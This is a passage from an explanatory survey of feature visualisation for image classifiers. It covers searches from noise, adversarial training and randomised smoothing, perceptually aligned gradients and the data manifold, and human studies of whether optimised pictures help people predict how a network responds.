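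Adversarial training also doesn't ensure that the network learns the right parts. Santurkar and colleagues trained another classifier to distinguish horses from zebras, using a per-pixel limit, and tried to turn photographs of zebras into horses. The attempt failed because the network seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Blue sky is a visible feature that small changes can't easily reverse, so adversarial training doesn't discourage the network from relying on it.

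### The seed was not static

Santurkar and colleagues started from random seed pictures fitted to each class, rather than from pure noise. They shrank the class's photographs to a quarter of their width and height, then calculated the average picture and how the pixel values vary together. They drew a random picture from the normal distribution with that average and variation, and enlarged it to full size. The resulting seed contains no clear object, but it has the typical colours of the class in roughly typical places, and neighbouring areas have similar colours, as in photographs. It carries more information about the class than the fixed wave strengths used in MACO, which are the same for every class.

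The search also had to stay within an L2 distance of 40 from the seed, which is about a tenth of the brightness range per pixel value if the change is spread evenly. Much of the broad colour and layout could therefore come from the seed, while the gradient had to supply most of the edges, textures and parts. Together, the seed and the distance limit acted as an image prior, although the objective didn't explicitly include one.

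Galloway and colleagues had already tried a similar search from pure noise. They drew pixel values from a bell curve centred on zero with a spread of 0.1, then took 100 gradient steps of size 0.01 toward each class, clipping the result to the valid range. They tested well-known adversarially trained networks, with per-pixel limits of 0.3 of the brightness range for digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The searches reached 100 per cent confidence for all ten classes of both datasets, on both adversarially trained and undefended networks.

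The pictures were mostly unconvincing. Galloway and colleagues could almost make out a 3, a 4 and a 7 in those from one defended digit network, and the ship pictures from the defended CIFAR-10 networks had some blue near the corners. The table lists these results alongside those of other searches on robust networks. In every case, the researchers themselves judged what the pictures looked like.

| Study | Data | Limit in training | Start | Result |
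|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 3 | Fitted to the class | Realistic pictures |
| Engstrom and colleagues | ImageNet | L2, 3 | Noise or photographs | Recognisable features of single units |
| Grathwohl and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | Noise | Some structure, but unrealistic |
| Galloway and colleagues | Digits | Per pixel, 0.3 | Noise | Mostly unconvincing |
| Galloway and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Per pixel, 8/255 | Noise | Mostly unconvincing |
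| Galloway and colleagues, small network | CIFAR-10 | Per pixel, 0.3 | Noise | Plausible pictures |

### What accounts for the difference

Starting from noise doesn't by itself prevent recognisable results. Engstrom and colleagues took 200 plain gradient steps to maximise single units in the last layer before the logits. In a robust network, a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern whether the search began with noise or with a photograph, and the pattern also appeared in the real photographs that excited the unit most. An ordinary network usually gave meaningless results. The researchers also started from noise and matched a photograph's activity in that layer, and the result resembled the photograph even when it came from a class that the network had never seen. (Feather and colleagues later found that people recognise such matched pictures less well than real photographs.)

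This is strong evidence that the network's gradient can produce recognisable features without any contribution from the seed. A class logit is a weighted sum of these units, so optimising for a high logit should produce the same features, though it could combine them in an arrangement that no real object has.

The seed probably affects how complete the picture looks. Grathwohl and colleagues got their unrealistic cars from the kind of L2 network that Santurkar and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, but started from noise instead of a seed fitted to the class. The comparison is imperfect because Grathwohl and colleagues show only one class, and their search may have stopped early because it required only 90 per cent confidence.

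The number of steps can't be the explanation, since Galloway and colleagues took more steps than Santurkar and colleagues. Their digit search could also move far enough, as 100 steps of 0.01 can take a pixel from black to white. The scale is less clear for CIFAR-10, where their paper gives a valid range of 0 to 255. If the noise and the steps use that scale too, the search began with an almost black picture and changed each value by only about one brightness level. The networks stretch each picture's contrast before classifying it, so in that case they would have received strong static, quite unlike their training pictures.

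The type of limit may explain the result on digits. Galloway and colleagues found that all but three of the 32 filters in the first layer of the defended digit networks were practically zero. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than rescale each pixel and cut off values below a threshold. Because digit images are mostly pure black and white, a threshold can remove most changes of up to 0.3. The network can therefore resist the attacks it trained on without learning better shapes, but a search allowed to change pixels by more than 0.3 gets past the threshold.

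The dataset may also matter. Santurkar and colleagues argue that a richer classification task makes a network learn finer features, and their pictures compared more favourably with those from other generators on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

But none of these factors is enough to cause failure. Galloway and colleagues also adversarially trained a small CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers, using a per-pixel limit on the perturbations and strong weight decay, which penalises large weights. Starting from noise and taking 100 steps of the same size, they got pictures they considered plausible. The network's confidence in them was only 29 to 54 per cent, so the result was acceptable on both counts, with plausible pictures and low confidence. On digits, strong weight decay produced plausible pen strokes even without adversarial training, at 35 to 52 per cent confidence.

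Adversarial training is therefore neither necessary nor always sufficient. It probably helps when it changes the network's behaviour well beyond the small region that the attacker explores. Strong weight decay may help in the same way, but it left the small network with an accuracy of only 56 per cent, about 32 points below that of the large defended network. None of these studies raised the same class score in the same robust network from both kinds of seed, which would be needed to separate the effect of the seed from the other factors.

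### Averaging over noise has a similar effect

Researchers can also make a network robust without an attacker. In randomised smoothing, the classifier's answer is its average answer over many noisy copies of the picture:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\right]$$

A small change to the picture can't change this average much, so one can prove that the answer stays the same within a certain distance. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether a smoothed network also gives recognisable pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs with $\sigma = 0.5$. At each step of the search they averaged the gradient of the class logit over 20 noisy copies. They tried raising the confidence instead of the logit, but the pictures looked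 less convincing.

The results resembled the target classes. Kaur and colleagues call this property perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following the gradient toward a class makes a picture look more like that class to a person. Their seeds were again fitted to each class, so this experiment didn't start from static either. The pictures often lacked overall coherence. For example, one of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

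The amount of noise affected how features of the class were arranged in the picture. When altering photographs toward a new class, the search tended to produce a single object with $\sigma = 1$, but scattered features of the class across the picture with $\sigma = 0.25$. This may be because strong noise hides the fine details of photographs first, so the network has to learn from the broad shapes that remain. The smoothed networks with more noise were also less accurate.

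These results are compatible with those of Feather and colleagues, who found that training on random changes did not make a network's metamers more recognisable. Their random changes were only as large as those in adversarial training, and random changes have to be much larger than an attacker's to move the score as far. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194 on an ImageNet picture, about 65 times the usual L2 limit of 3.

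*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a mathematical reason for the effect. It proves that how quickly noise changes the training loss depends on how the classifier's gradient lines up with the direction in which real pictures become more probable. Training with noise therefore affects the gradient's direction as well as its size.

### Gradients that follow the data manifold

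Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the pattern with the geometry of the data manifold. At any photograph, a small change can point along the manifold, toward other natural pictures, or away from it, toward unnatural ones. A network is off-manifold robust if changes away from the manifold account for only a small share of its sensitivity:

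$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\right]^2}{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+u)-f(x)\right]^2} \le \rho$$

Here $f$ is the network's output for one class, $u$ is random noise, and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of the noise that points away from the manifold.

They prove that for very small noise this share equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points away from the manifold. A tiny change $u$ alters the output by $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average square of that alteration is proportional to the gradient's squared length. If the gradient has a component of 3 along the manifold and 4 away from it, then 16/25, or 64 per cent, of the network's sensitivity is to unnatural changes. If training reduces the 4 to 1, the share falls to 10 per cent, and the gradient points mostly along the manifold of natural pictures.

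Most directions lead away from the manifold. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the researchers treated the manifold as having 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072. About 96 per cent of a random gradient's squared length would then point away from it, so a gradient is unlikely to follow the manifold by chance.

An ideal classifier, which knows exactly how probable each picture is under each class, has such a gradient:

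$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right points along the manifold, toward pictures that are more probable under one of the classes, so their combination also points along the manifold. Strictly, an ideal classifier is undefined away from the manifold, because no class has any pictures there. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a little noise to the data, so that every picture has some probability.

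They then divide each picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. If cats and dogs appear against the same kinds of background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The distractor contributes the same amount, $d$, to the gradient for every class. Since the probabilities add up to one, its total contribution is $d - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\,d = 0$. Following the ideal gradient therefore changes only the animal, just as the search in the two-pixel example changed only $x_1$.

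This could explain why following a robust gradient draws recognisable parts, but it doesn't guarantee a complete picture. Even an ideal gradient leaves out whatever the classes share, though a seed fitted to the class can supply some of that. The division also fails in large datasets with many varied classes. Srinivas and colleagues note that the background helps to predict the label in these datasets, so the whole picture may count as signal.

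### Why robust training changes some directions more than others

Adversarial training and smoothing penalise sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why they should favour the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Reducing that sensitivity raises the classification loss, while reducing sensitivity to unnatural changes does not. As the penalty increases, the unnatural part of the gradient should therefore shrink first. They have no general proof of this for deep networks, so they tested it.

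They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, smoothing and a direct penalty on the length of the gradient. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses each picture into 128 numbers. They also compared each network's gradients at real photographs with the directions in which a diffusion model would change them to make the photographs more probable. As robustness increased, the networks went through three regimes.

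| Regime | Sensitivity away from the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Resemblance to the diffusion model's directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High | Moderate | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Low | About the same as before | Still high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Declining |

Results on small ImageNet pictures followed the same pattern. On full-sized ImageNet pictures, the resemblance also rose with robustness, but the researchers used existing networks and didn't train any to be excessively robust. The third regime shows that more robustness isn't always better for making pictures, because a network that is insensitive to all small changes is also insensitive to the ones that would turn a cat into a dog.

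To test the part about distractors, they placed the letter A above or below each handwritten digit. The letter was always the same, so it carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network.

The evidence has two main gaps. The comparison with the diffusion model uses a similarity measure computed by AlexNet, so it doesn't directly test what people see. Also, all the gradients were measured at real photographs, and the theorem about small changes doesn't establish where the gradient points when the picture is random noise. Galloway and colleagues' results are compatible with the theory if the large defended networks had good gradients near photographs but not near noise.

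### Do better gradients make a network robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse, whether training a network to have recognisable gradients makes it robust. They trained networks only on unaltered photographs, but added a penalty when the gradient for a class differed in direction from a target they supplied. The simplest target pointed from the photograph toward an arbitrary picture of the class, and another toward the average of the class. The most principled target came from a diffusion model. Following Bayes' rule, they took the direction that makes the picture more probable under the class and subtracted the direction that makes it more probable overall.

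The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in per cent. The attacks used an L2 limit of 0.5 or a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients toward one picture per class | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Gradients toward the class average | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
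| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial training, per pixel | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

Aligning the gradients gave the network much of the robustness of adversarial training, but lost more accuracy on ordinary photographs than adversarial training did. With a stronger penalty, the network was more robust and alterations toward a class looked more like the class. On a vision transformer trained from scratch, the diffusion targets gave higher accuracy than adversarial training, both on ordinary photographs (85.8 against 72.8 per cent) and under the L2 attack (61.0 against 43.0 per cent).

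The theory of Srinivas and colleagues predicts this, because a gradient that points along the manifold makes the network less sensitive to unnatural changes. The crudest target, an arbitrary photograph of a frog, is a poor guide to how an ideal classifier would change a truck, but gradients pointing toward it still protected the network from nearly half of the L2 attacks. Some of the robustness may therefore come from keeping noise out of the gradient, regardless of how accurately the gradient depicts the class.

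Kawar and colleagues tested whether robust gradients still help when a strong diffusion model already makes the pictures realistic. They guided the model toward ImageNet classes with an adversarially trained classifier instead of the usual one. The Fréchet distance improved only from 2.97 to 2.85. Human raters preferred the robust classifier's pictures in 40.4 per cent of 5,018 comparisons and the ordinary one's in 32.4 per cent, and saw no difference in the rest. The gain may be small because the diffusion model already rules out unnatural pictures. The ordinary classifier had also been trained on noisy photographs, which Kaur and colleagues found improves gradients by itself.

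### Robust networks that also model the pictures

Several researchers have tried to combine adversarial training with the energy-based approach of Grathwohl and colleagues, in which low energy means a probable picture. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) explains the pictures from robust classifiers in terms of energy and proposes a joint training method to improve them. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also aims for a single network that classifies well, resists attacks and generates pictures. It trains the network to assign low energy to real photographs and high energy to improbable pictures, including adversarial examples.

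This approach could address the main weakness of adversarial training for searches that start from noise, which is that the attacker stays close to photographs. If a network gave static a high energy, a search that lowered the energy would have to make the picture more natural. A search that only raised the confidence might not, because the probability of the picture cancels out when the confidence is calculated.

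The most recent work on robust networks doesn't settle how they respond to static. Two 2025 studies included such networks, but Lukas and colleagues matched the activity produced by a photograph instead of raising a class score, and Tausani and colleagues searched through a generator. No published study appears to have repeated Galloway and colleagues' test, which raised a class score from pure noise without a prior, on the largest robust networks of 2025 and 2026.

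## Does a recognisable result show how the network sees photographs?

With a suitable prior or an adversarially trained network, a search from noise can produce a picture that people recognise. If the picture for "fox" shows pointed ears and orange fur, the network does not necessarily recognise photographs of foxes by those features. The search only ensures that the picture gets a high score, and the network may compute the score for a photograph differently. Researchers have looked for such differences inside the network and tested whether optimised pictures help people predict how a network responds to photographs.

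### Comparing the activity layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues compared how GoogLeNet processes optimised pictures and photographs of the same class. They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten pictures for each by raising the class logit, using the method from *Feature Visualization*. They then recorded each layer's activity for these pictures and for correctly classified photographs.

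To compare two pictures at a layer, they ranked the activity values for each picture and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even photographs of unrelated things excite some of the same units. The researchers therefore rescaled it using two baselines:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{opt}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

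Here $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the average correlation between optimised pictures and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average for two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average for photographs of different classes. If $s$ is 1, an optimised fox resembles a photographed fox as closely as another photographed fox does, and if $s$ is 0, it resembles the photographed fox only as closely as a photograph of a pizza does.

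$s$ was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The low values in the earliest layers matter little, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and a picture can have odd colours and still show the right object. The low values in many middle layers matter more, because units there respond to more complex patterns. Some of the rise near the end is expected, since the search raises the class logit and the last layers feed directly into it. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activity in a late layer doesn't prove that it arose in the same way.

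To check whether the network simply processes any unfamiliar picture differently, they also recalculated the baselines with photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, activity was still more similar between two photographs of the same unfamiliar thing than between an optimised picture and a photograph of the same ImageNet class. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, although optimised pictures may be much more unfamiliar to the network than any photograph.

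Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how networks process natural images, which may be too strong. The correlation compares activity position by position, so a picture with ears in unusual places could score low even if it excited the same ear detectors as a photograph. The experiment also covers only one network and one way of making the pictures. It does show that a recognisable picture can get a high class score without producing the activity that photographs of the class usually do.

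A search can aim for that activity directly. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, records how often each channel at several layers responds weakly or strongly to photographs of the class. It then changes the noise until it produces a similar mix of responses. This discourages repetition, because an image that repeats an ear many times would produce too many strong responses. In the researchers' tests, including some with people, the resulting images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods.

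Pictures made this way should do well in the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, because the search aims for activity similar to that produced by photographs. But the photographs also contain backgrounds, and the search may reproduce these whether or not the network uses them. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues reduce the problem by giving more weight to activity that affects the chosen unit. This helps keep grass out of the picture for a unit that detects beaks. VITAL still has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, perhaps because it matches the strengths of the responses and ignores their positions.

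### What the highest-scoring picture leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what anyone could learn from optimised pictures if the search worked perfectly. In their theorems, an observer sees the pictures that excite a unit most and least, along with the unit's response to each, and must then predict the unit's response to any other picture.

An observer who guesses that a unit's response to a photograph is halfway between its minimum and maximum is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no way of interpreting the two extreme pictures can guarantee a smaller error, even if the observer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. Every unit has a counterpart with the same extreme pictures and the same responses to them, and the observer will do badly on at least one of the two units. A second theorem is that the observer can't even be sure whether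 a response is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

An example with two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows why. Suppose two units respond as follows:

$$f_A = 0.1 + 0.9x_1 - 0.1x_2, \qquad f_B = 0.9 + 0.1x_1 - 0.9x_2$$

Both units respond most strongly to the picture (1, 0), with a value of 1, and least strongly to (0, 1), with a value of 0, so their optimised pictures are identical. But for the picture (1, 1), the first unit's response is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. The optimised pictures show whether each pixel should be bright or dark, but not how much each pixel affects the response.

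For linear units, an L2 penalty can solve this problem. If pixel values are unlimited, the search ends at a picture proportional to the weights, so the two units would give different pictures. This doesn't generally hold for deep networks, because no single set of pixel weights describes their response to every picture.

The theorems prove that a misleading unit exists, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most, so the theorems give no reason to prefer photographs to optimised pictures. However, someone with access to a network can deliberately make its optimised pictures misleading. Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that their optimised pictures changed completely while their accuracy on photographs stayed almost the same.

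### Do the pictures help people predict a response?

Optimised pictures could be useful even without a guarantee. Most tests of this have used units inside the network instead of class scores, so they apply only indirectly to pictures of a class.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people reference pictures for a channel of GoogLeNet, either optimised pictures or the photographs that gave the most extreme responses. Participants then chose which of two new photographs excited the channel strongly. They were more accurate with photographs as references, and about 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers. Experts did no better than other participants.

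This design may favour photographs because the new photographs came from the same dataset as the references, so participants could match a familiar scene even if something else in it excited the channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore tested whether people could identify the part of a photograph that excited the channel (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square hiding a different area. In one copy the square reduced the response as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Fifty people in each group had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more.

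The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Test | Optimised pictures | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, sets of references | 82 | 92 | Near 50 |
| Borowski and colleagues, one reference | 65 | 73 | Not part of this test |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67 | 66–67 | 60 |

In the test with covered photographs, optimised pictures did about as well as reference photographs, though they should have had a clear advantage if they isolate what excites a channel. Choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have been right about 63 per cent of the time, so neither kind of reference added much. But the covering squares were all the same size and often couldn't cover exactly the feature that mattered, so the test may have missed a small advantage.

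The result may also depend on how researchers make the pictures. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a study that used the same kind of test with covered photographs found a significant benefit from MACO pictures but not from Fourier pictures.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), a much larger study, returned to the choice between two whole photographs. It tested 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 people. For every network, photographs helped participants more than optimised pictures did. Optimised pictures from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 helped significantly more than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but still much less than photographs.

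These tests used new photographs that produced the most extreme responses. For two of the networks, the researchers made the task slightly harder by choosing photographs from around the 99th percentile of responses. People's accuracy with optimised pictures fell almost to chance, and their accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. So people who can tell which photographs excite a unit most may still know little about its more typical responses, the gap that the theorems describe.

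Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with asking people to choose between two photographs. They replaced the reference photographs that excited a unit most with ones that ranked in the middle, which carried almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have done no better than chance, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could still see the photographs that excited the unit least and rule out an answer that resembled them.

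Some of the accuracy in the earlier studies therefore came from elimination. It is unclear whether elimination helped people more when the references were photographs. It can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, though, because Borowski and colleagues still found an advantage when participants saw only a single picture that excited the channel.

To stop people from answering by elimination, Colin and colleagues asked them to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature, or to describe the feature in words. Participants always saw a MACO picture together with nine photographs and maps of where the feature occurred, so the results don't show how much the optimised picture helped. The study also found that people can feel they understand a feature when they don't. Among six vision transformers, participants were most confident when describing the features of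 DINOv2, a self-supervised network, but they were worst at locating these features and their descriptions agreed least with one another.

### One picture for a varied class

A picture of a class faces a further problem when the class contains very different things. Bell peppers can be red, yellow or green, and photographs show them whole or cut open, alone or in groups. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that an ordinary search draws fragments of several kinds of pepper in different parts of the same picture. They designed a method that makes a separate picture of each kind:

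1. Run the class's roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and record the 4,096 activity values for each in the last layer before the logits.
2. Use these values to place the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
3. Divide the map into ten groups.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group.
5. Start a search for the class from each average picture, with penalties and random shifts.

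For "bell pepper", this produced images of a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant or on a cutting board. For "grocery store", it produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front. All of these raise the same class score, so any one of them alone would give a misleading idea of what the network accepts.

The photographs supplied much of this variety. Researchers had to group them before the search began, and the average picture of each group already had typical colours and a rough layout, like the seeds that Santurkar and colleagues used. The network also ranked "custard apple" or "fig" first for some of the finished grocery-store pictures, with "grocery store" second, which is reasonable because many training photographs of grocery stores show little except fruit.

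*Feature Visualization* produces varied pictures without sorting photographs first. It optimises several pictures together and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. According to the guide, this term can make the pictures differ in unnatural ways or add unrelated details such as eyes.

### Separating causes from what accompanies them

*Feature Visualization* makes the main argument for optimised pictures, which is that optimisation can separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. Suppose that a unit responds to grass, and that nearly every training photograph with grass also contains a cow. The photographs that excite the unit most will show cows, and people may conclude that it detects cows. If grass alone raises the score, a search that starts from noise needn't add a cow.

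The guide also uses the pictures to suggest hypotheses, which it then tests on photographs. A single optimised picture for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the top of a dog's head. When the guide's method produced several different pictures, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to detect mainly the texture of fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. Photographs of dogs alone would not have shown whether the unit was responding to the fur or the head.

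This argument works best when the prior is weak. A generator trained on photographs might add a cow to the grass because the two usually appear together, which would make the result look more realistic but repeat the misleading association. Geirhos and colleagues point out that such a picture could even pass their comparison with photographs. A weak prior avoids this risk, but the search may then find patterns that rarely occur in photographs. These patterns cause a high response, but the network may respond to real photographs for other reasons.

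*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a picture optimised using a model that predicts brain activity. The picture raised the predicted response of a brain region associated with faces to about four times the level for a portrait photograph. The paper warns that this doesn't mean the model treats the picture as a face in any everyday sense.

Geirhos and colleagues accept that optimised pictures are useful for exploring a network, but recommend against using them to confirm a conclusion. They advise combining the pictures with photographs and other methods.

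### How recent studies check their pictures

Many recent studies make pictures of features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use these features because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things, like the unit in *Feature Visualization* that responds to cats, foxes and cars. *SALVE* (2025), for example, starts from random noise and uses penalties and random transformations to make pictures of the features that matter most for a given class. However, a feature can matter for a class even if its picture is inaccurate.

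*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* applies the approach to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. For one feature, the optimised pictures showed coloured strokes running from top left to bottom right. The dataset images that activated this feature had no object or texture in common, but on inspection they shared the same diagonal arrangement. This supports the claim that optimisation can suggest hypotheses that people would easily miss if they looked only at examples.

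The study compares its pictures with dataset images by eye, without measuring how well they predict a response. The optimised picture's activation reached 10.6, well above the feature's highest values in normal use, which were between 3 and 4. The search started from an image that the model generated while the researchers amplified the feature, and it collapsed into noise without this starting image. A simple test of the diagonal hypothesis would be to mirror the dataset images, which reverses the diagonal but keeps the objects, and check whether the feature's response falls.

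*Probing the Probes* compares two ways of locating a concept inside a network. The pictures optimised for one of them contained more background, such as water around boats and roads under cars. The real examples that most closely matched each version of the concept showed the same difference. But the networks had learned from photographs in which boats usually appear on water, so this agreement alone can't establish whether the water caused the response.

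Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, measured influence directly on real photographs. An earlier method, TEXTER, makes an optimised picture of the features behind a decision and then describes it in words. Yamauchi and colleagues were concerned that the picture might contain things that played no part in the decision. For each description, they used CLIP to find the change in the classifier's internal features that would make a photograph fit the description better. They then checked whether a small step in that direction would raise or lower the logit of the predicted class.

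On ResNet-50, TEXTER's top description corresponded to a step that lowered the logit in 25.4 per cent of cases, compared with 39.0 per cent for a method that describes the photograph without making an optimised picture. A lower figure is better. TEXTER also did better on three of the other four networks, but worse on the fourth, a self-supervised vision transformer (62.5 per cent compared with 48.7). This suggests that optimised pictures can help to identify what influenced a decision, but that their value varies between networks.

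Yamauchi and colleagues' method scored only 3.6 per cent on ResNet-50, where lower is better, but a good result was likely because the method chooses descriptions by the same measure used to score them. The measure also depends on how accurately CLIP connects words with the classifier's features.
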